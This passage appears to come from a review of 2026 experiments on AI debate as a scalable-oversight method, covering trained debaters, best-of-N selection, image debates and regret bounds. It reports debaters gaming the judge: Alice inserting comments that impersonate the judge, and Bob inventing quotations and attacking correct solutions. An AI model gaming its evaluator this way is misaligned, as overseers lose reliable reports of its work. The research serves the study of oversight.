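| Judge who also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first method and the third. The difference in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they overstate its statistical certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

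Staying accurate after the peak matters more than reaching a slightly higher one, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained this kind of trick. With Bob, her reward rose less and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

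Slower training may explain part of this. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Training Alice equally slowly without Bob would show how much of the protection came from him.

### What Bob learned

Bob did not become honest. One of his prompts included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but he lost reward whenever the judge sided with Alice. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of the problem. In early runs with no word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, debate training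 will probably teach the critic to exploit the judge.

They also trained Bob separately, using the right answers. He learned to say whether a solution was correct, but when trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Being able to recognize a correct solution was therefore not enough to win the judge over, perhaps because the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for Bob to learn from. In the theorems, by contrast, a truthful critic can always lead the judge to something the judge can check.

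A third statement, in which Alice replies to Bob, made no difference with the normal judge but helped with a weaker one. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob then often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge believed him. Alice's reply raised accuracy nearly to the level of the two-statement debate with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals made no difference with prompted models, but left open whether they would affect training.

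In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This suggests, encouragingly, that a bad starting point doesn't have to lead to a bad result. But an instruction in a prompt is easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in training, and an Alice who deliberately avoided strategies that earn reward would be a harder case.

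A separate 2026 experiment shows that accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse. Researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on questions from the MATH dataset, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer version of the debate, Bob learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct, then to denounce it in his final statement, when Alice could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but Alice's accuracy on new questions kept rising.

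This is possible because the training compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. He wrongly rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns a higher reward on average than a wrong one, so Alice learns to be correct. She would learn nothing if he accepted 95% of both. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong solution rewards bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. The evidence from the MATH experiment is preliminary, because the reported runs used a single random seed and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the version without Bob.

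### Did play settle?

Kenton and colleagues looked for signs of an equilibrium by matching each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently and there were no clear cycles, so training seems to have levelled off.

That is weaker than showing an equilibrium, because a Bob from 5% later in the run is probably not the best possible reply to Alice, and a different kind of critique might still beat her. Training Bob further against a fixed Alice would be a better test, but when the researchers froze Alice, they rewarded Bob for the truth rather than for winning.

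The researchers used the word limit to rule out a strategy that had won Bob almost every debate. A protocol's designers can choose any rules, but if play did reach an equilibrium, it was an equilibrium of the game with short critiques. A stronger Bob might find a way to mislead the judge in 150 words.

The debates were also too short to test the main complexity results. Alice and Bob made two or three statements and never broke a claim into parts. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. If he noticed a flaw in Alice's reasoning, he might still have to solve the problem himself, because flawed reasoning can end in a correct answer. In the primes example, by contrast, the judge has one number to check at the end of the debate.

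### Choosing the best of many arguments

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies scalable oversight, imitated training without changing any model. It used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a scoring method picks the highest-scoring one. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each debate, and its probability of answering "yes" was the score.

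If we rank the 50 solutions from worst to best, the chance that best-of-n picks the one with rank r is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

When n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen. When n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance, and one of the top ten is chosen 89% of the time. The group could therefore increase the selection pressure on each debater separately, by selecting Bob's harshest critiques and then the solutions from Alice that held up best against them. This follows the order in the theorems, where Bob replies to whatever Alice has chosen.

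The study covered 28 questions in programming, formal proofs and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming questions, it lowered accuracy while Alice's win rate rose. Adding a critic removed this effect. Replies from Alice improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

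Selecting stronger critiques made no detectable difference overall. In the group's follow-up, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, but choosing the harshest one added little, except on programming questions with replies. Most of the benefit may therefore come from a steadier score rather than from the contest between the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than having no critic, so they consider training both debaters essential. The conclusions may differ because the two methods turn up different kinds of tricks. Best-of-N selection works on one question at a time and can only choose among things the model already says. Training can teach a model a trick that works on almost every question, such as impersonating the judge, and an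 unchanging critic may never expose it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't show what carries over between questions, and suspects that stronger critics might help once Alice has learned to beat ordinary ones.

One of the group's examples also shows why winning critiques need checking. Alice had written a program to calculate the average number of moves a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with N branches of length M. She used the wrong formula, N × M × (N × M + N − 1). A weak critique included no counterexample, and the judge still gave her a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique used the case of two branches of length 1, where the formula gives 6, and gave 4 as the correct answer. The judge then lowered her chance of being right to zero.

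Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5. The walk takes one move to reach the first end, one to return to the centre, and an average of three more to reach the other end. The judge reached the right verdict because of a false calculation. This counts as a success in the accuracy figures, but a critic rewarded for this is learning to sound precise, and sounding precise would work just as well against a correct program.

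### Perfect players and an imperfect judge

A 2026 version of the old image experiment removed the doubt about equilibrium because a computer could work out the best play exactly. The judge, a small neural network, saw only four of an image's 36 cells, which can be chosen in 58,905 ways. Alice named what the image showed. Without an opponent, she then chose all four cells. In the debate, Bob chose two of them and tried to lower the judge's confidence in her answer.

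The researchers varied the players' strength by quantilisation, which means picking at random from a player's best k moves. With k = 1 the player is perfect, and with the largest possible k it moves at random. The judge had learned from randomly chosen cells and did not change. Without Bob, making Alice stronger reduced her accuracy at naming images by 3 to 23 percentage points across six datasets. She became better at finding unusual sets of cells that misled the judge. With Bob, her accuracy at full strength was between 4 points lower and 2 points higher than under random play.

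Bob therefore prevented most of the damage, but the judge's errors still limited the result, and even perfect debate was hardly better than showing the judge random cells. When both players were equally strong, debate never beat random play by more than about 3 points, whatever their strength.

The researchers then retrained the judge on the cells that the players actually chose, and gave it Alice's answer. In this part, they searched only a sample of the possible moves. On handwritten digits, the judge was right 94.4% of the time without Bob, about 93% to 94% of the time when Alice chose two cells and then Bob chose two, and 88% to 89% of the time when they took turns choosing one cell. The judge had learned to accept Alice's answer most of the time, but rejected it often enough to discourage lying. As in feature debate, the debaters could only show evidence, so debates with claims and commitments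 might do better.

One scoring rule led to an equilibrium that was useless to the judge. Bob also had to name a digit, and each player's reward was the judge's confidence in that player's answer minus its confidence in the other's. When Alice's answer was strong, Bob's best move was to copy it. Both rewards were then zero whatever cells they showed, so neither player had a reason to choose informative ones. In a version where the judge couldn't see the answers, Alice named the correct digit about 94% of the time, but the judge was right only 58% of the time. The researchers fixed this by making Bob wait until all the cells were visible before naming his digit. The original debate game also lets both debaters give the same answer, so it could have the same problem.

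### Can players learn an equilibrium in so large a game?

A computer could solve the image game because it had few moves. In a debate in ordinary language, the number of possible statements, N, is enormous. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked when players could still learn to play well. They measured learning by external regret, which is the total reward a player would have earned over T games by always making the best single move, minus what the player actually earned. If both players keep their regret low in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

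Even if each player has an oracle that finds the best reply to the opponent's past moves in one step, this does not guarantee low regret, because always playing that reply makes a player predictable. In a coin-matching game, a player who always picks the side that would have won most often so far can lose every round to an opponent who anticipates this, even though one of the two sides, played every round, would have won at least half. With only a best-reply oracle, an efficient player's regret can grow like √N, where N is the number of possible statements. For statements 1,000 bits long, √N is about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

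A player can solve this problem by adding random noise to each move's past score before choosing the move with the highest total. Regret over T debates is then at most proportional to √(T ln N), where N is the number of possible moves. For 1,000-bit statements, ln N is only about 693. If the hidden constant is 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average regret per debate falls to 0.05 after about 280,000 debates. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that limits internal regret, which is what a player could have gained by replacing every use of one move with another. In their small debate experiments, adding noise improved results in some settings.

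This shows that the number of possible statements doesn't by itself make an equilibrium unlearnable. But language-model training is not an oracle that finds the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ statements. The guarantee also concerns the average of all past play, while a developer would normally deploy the last version of the model, whose strategy could still be changing when training stops. If the judge makes systematic errors, the players will learn an equilibrium that exploits those errors.

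### Following the training advice

For the leader-follower equilibrium in their theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the debaters unequal roles, asking Bob for explicit probabilities and updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The 2026 experiments followed this advice to different degrees:

| Experiment | Unequal roles | Bob gives probabilities | How Bob keeps up with Alice |
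|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and Hou | Yes | Yes | Five updates for each of hers |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | No | Updates in the same steps, with shared weights |
| MATH questions with Qwen | Yes | No | Updates in the same steps |
| Arcadia Alignment | Yes | No | Selection among critiques of each solution |
| Images, with an unchanging judge | Yes | No | Exact best reply at full strength |

The experiment that followed the advice most closely had the worst result, but it also used by far the weakest language models, so its result is not a fair test of the advice.

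The second recommendation addresses a problem in both experiments that trained strong models. Bob earned nothing by admitting that a solution was correct, so he learned to attack everything. In prover-estimator debate, if he gives a true subclaim a probability of 10% and the debate ends there, Alice says this is too low, and she gains 0.9 while he loses 0.9. Bob therefore loses reward for unjustified criticism, as long as the judge gets that last question right.

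The third recommendation is harder to follow when Alice and Bob share one set of weights, which is the setup that takes the fewest resources to train. Every update to Bob then also changes Alice, so she can't stay fixed while he catches up. Separate weights would solve this, but Kenton and colleagues note that they would double the memory required.
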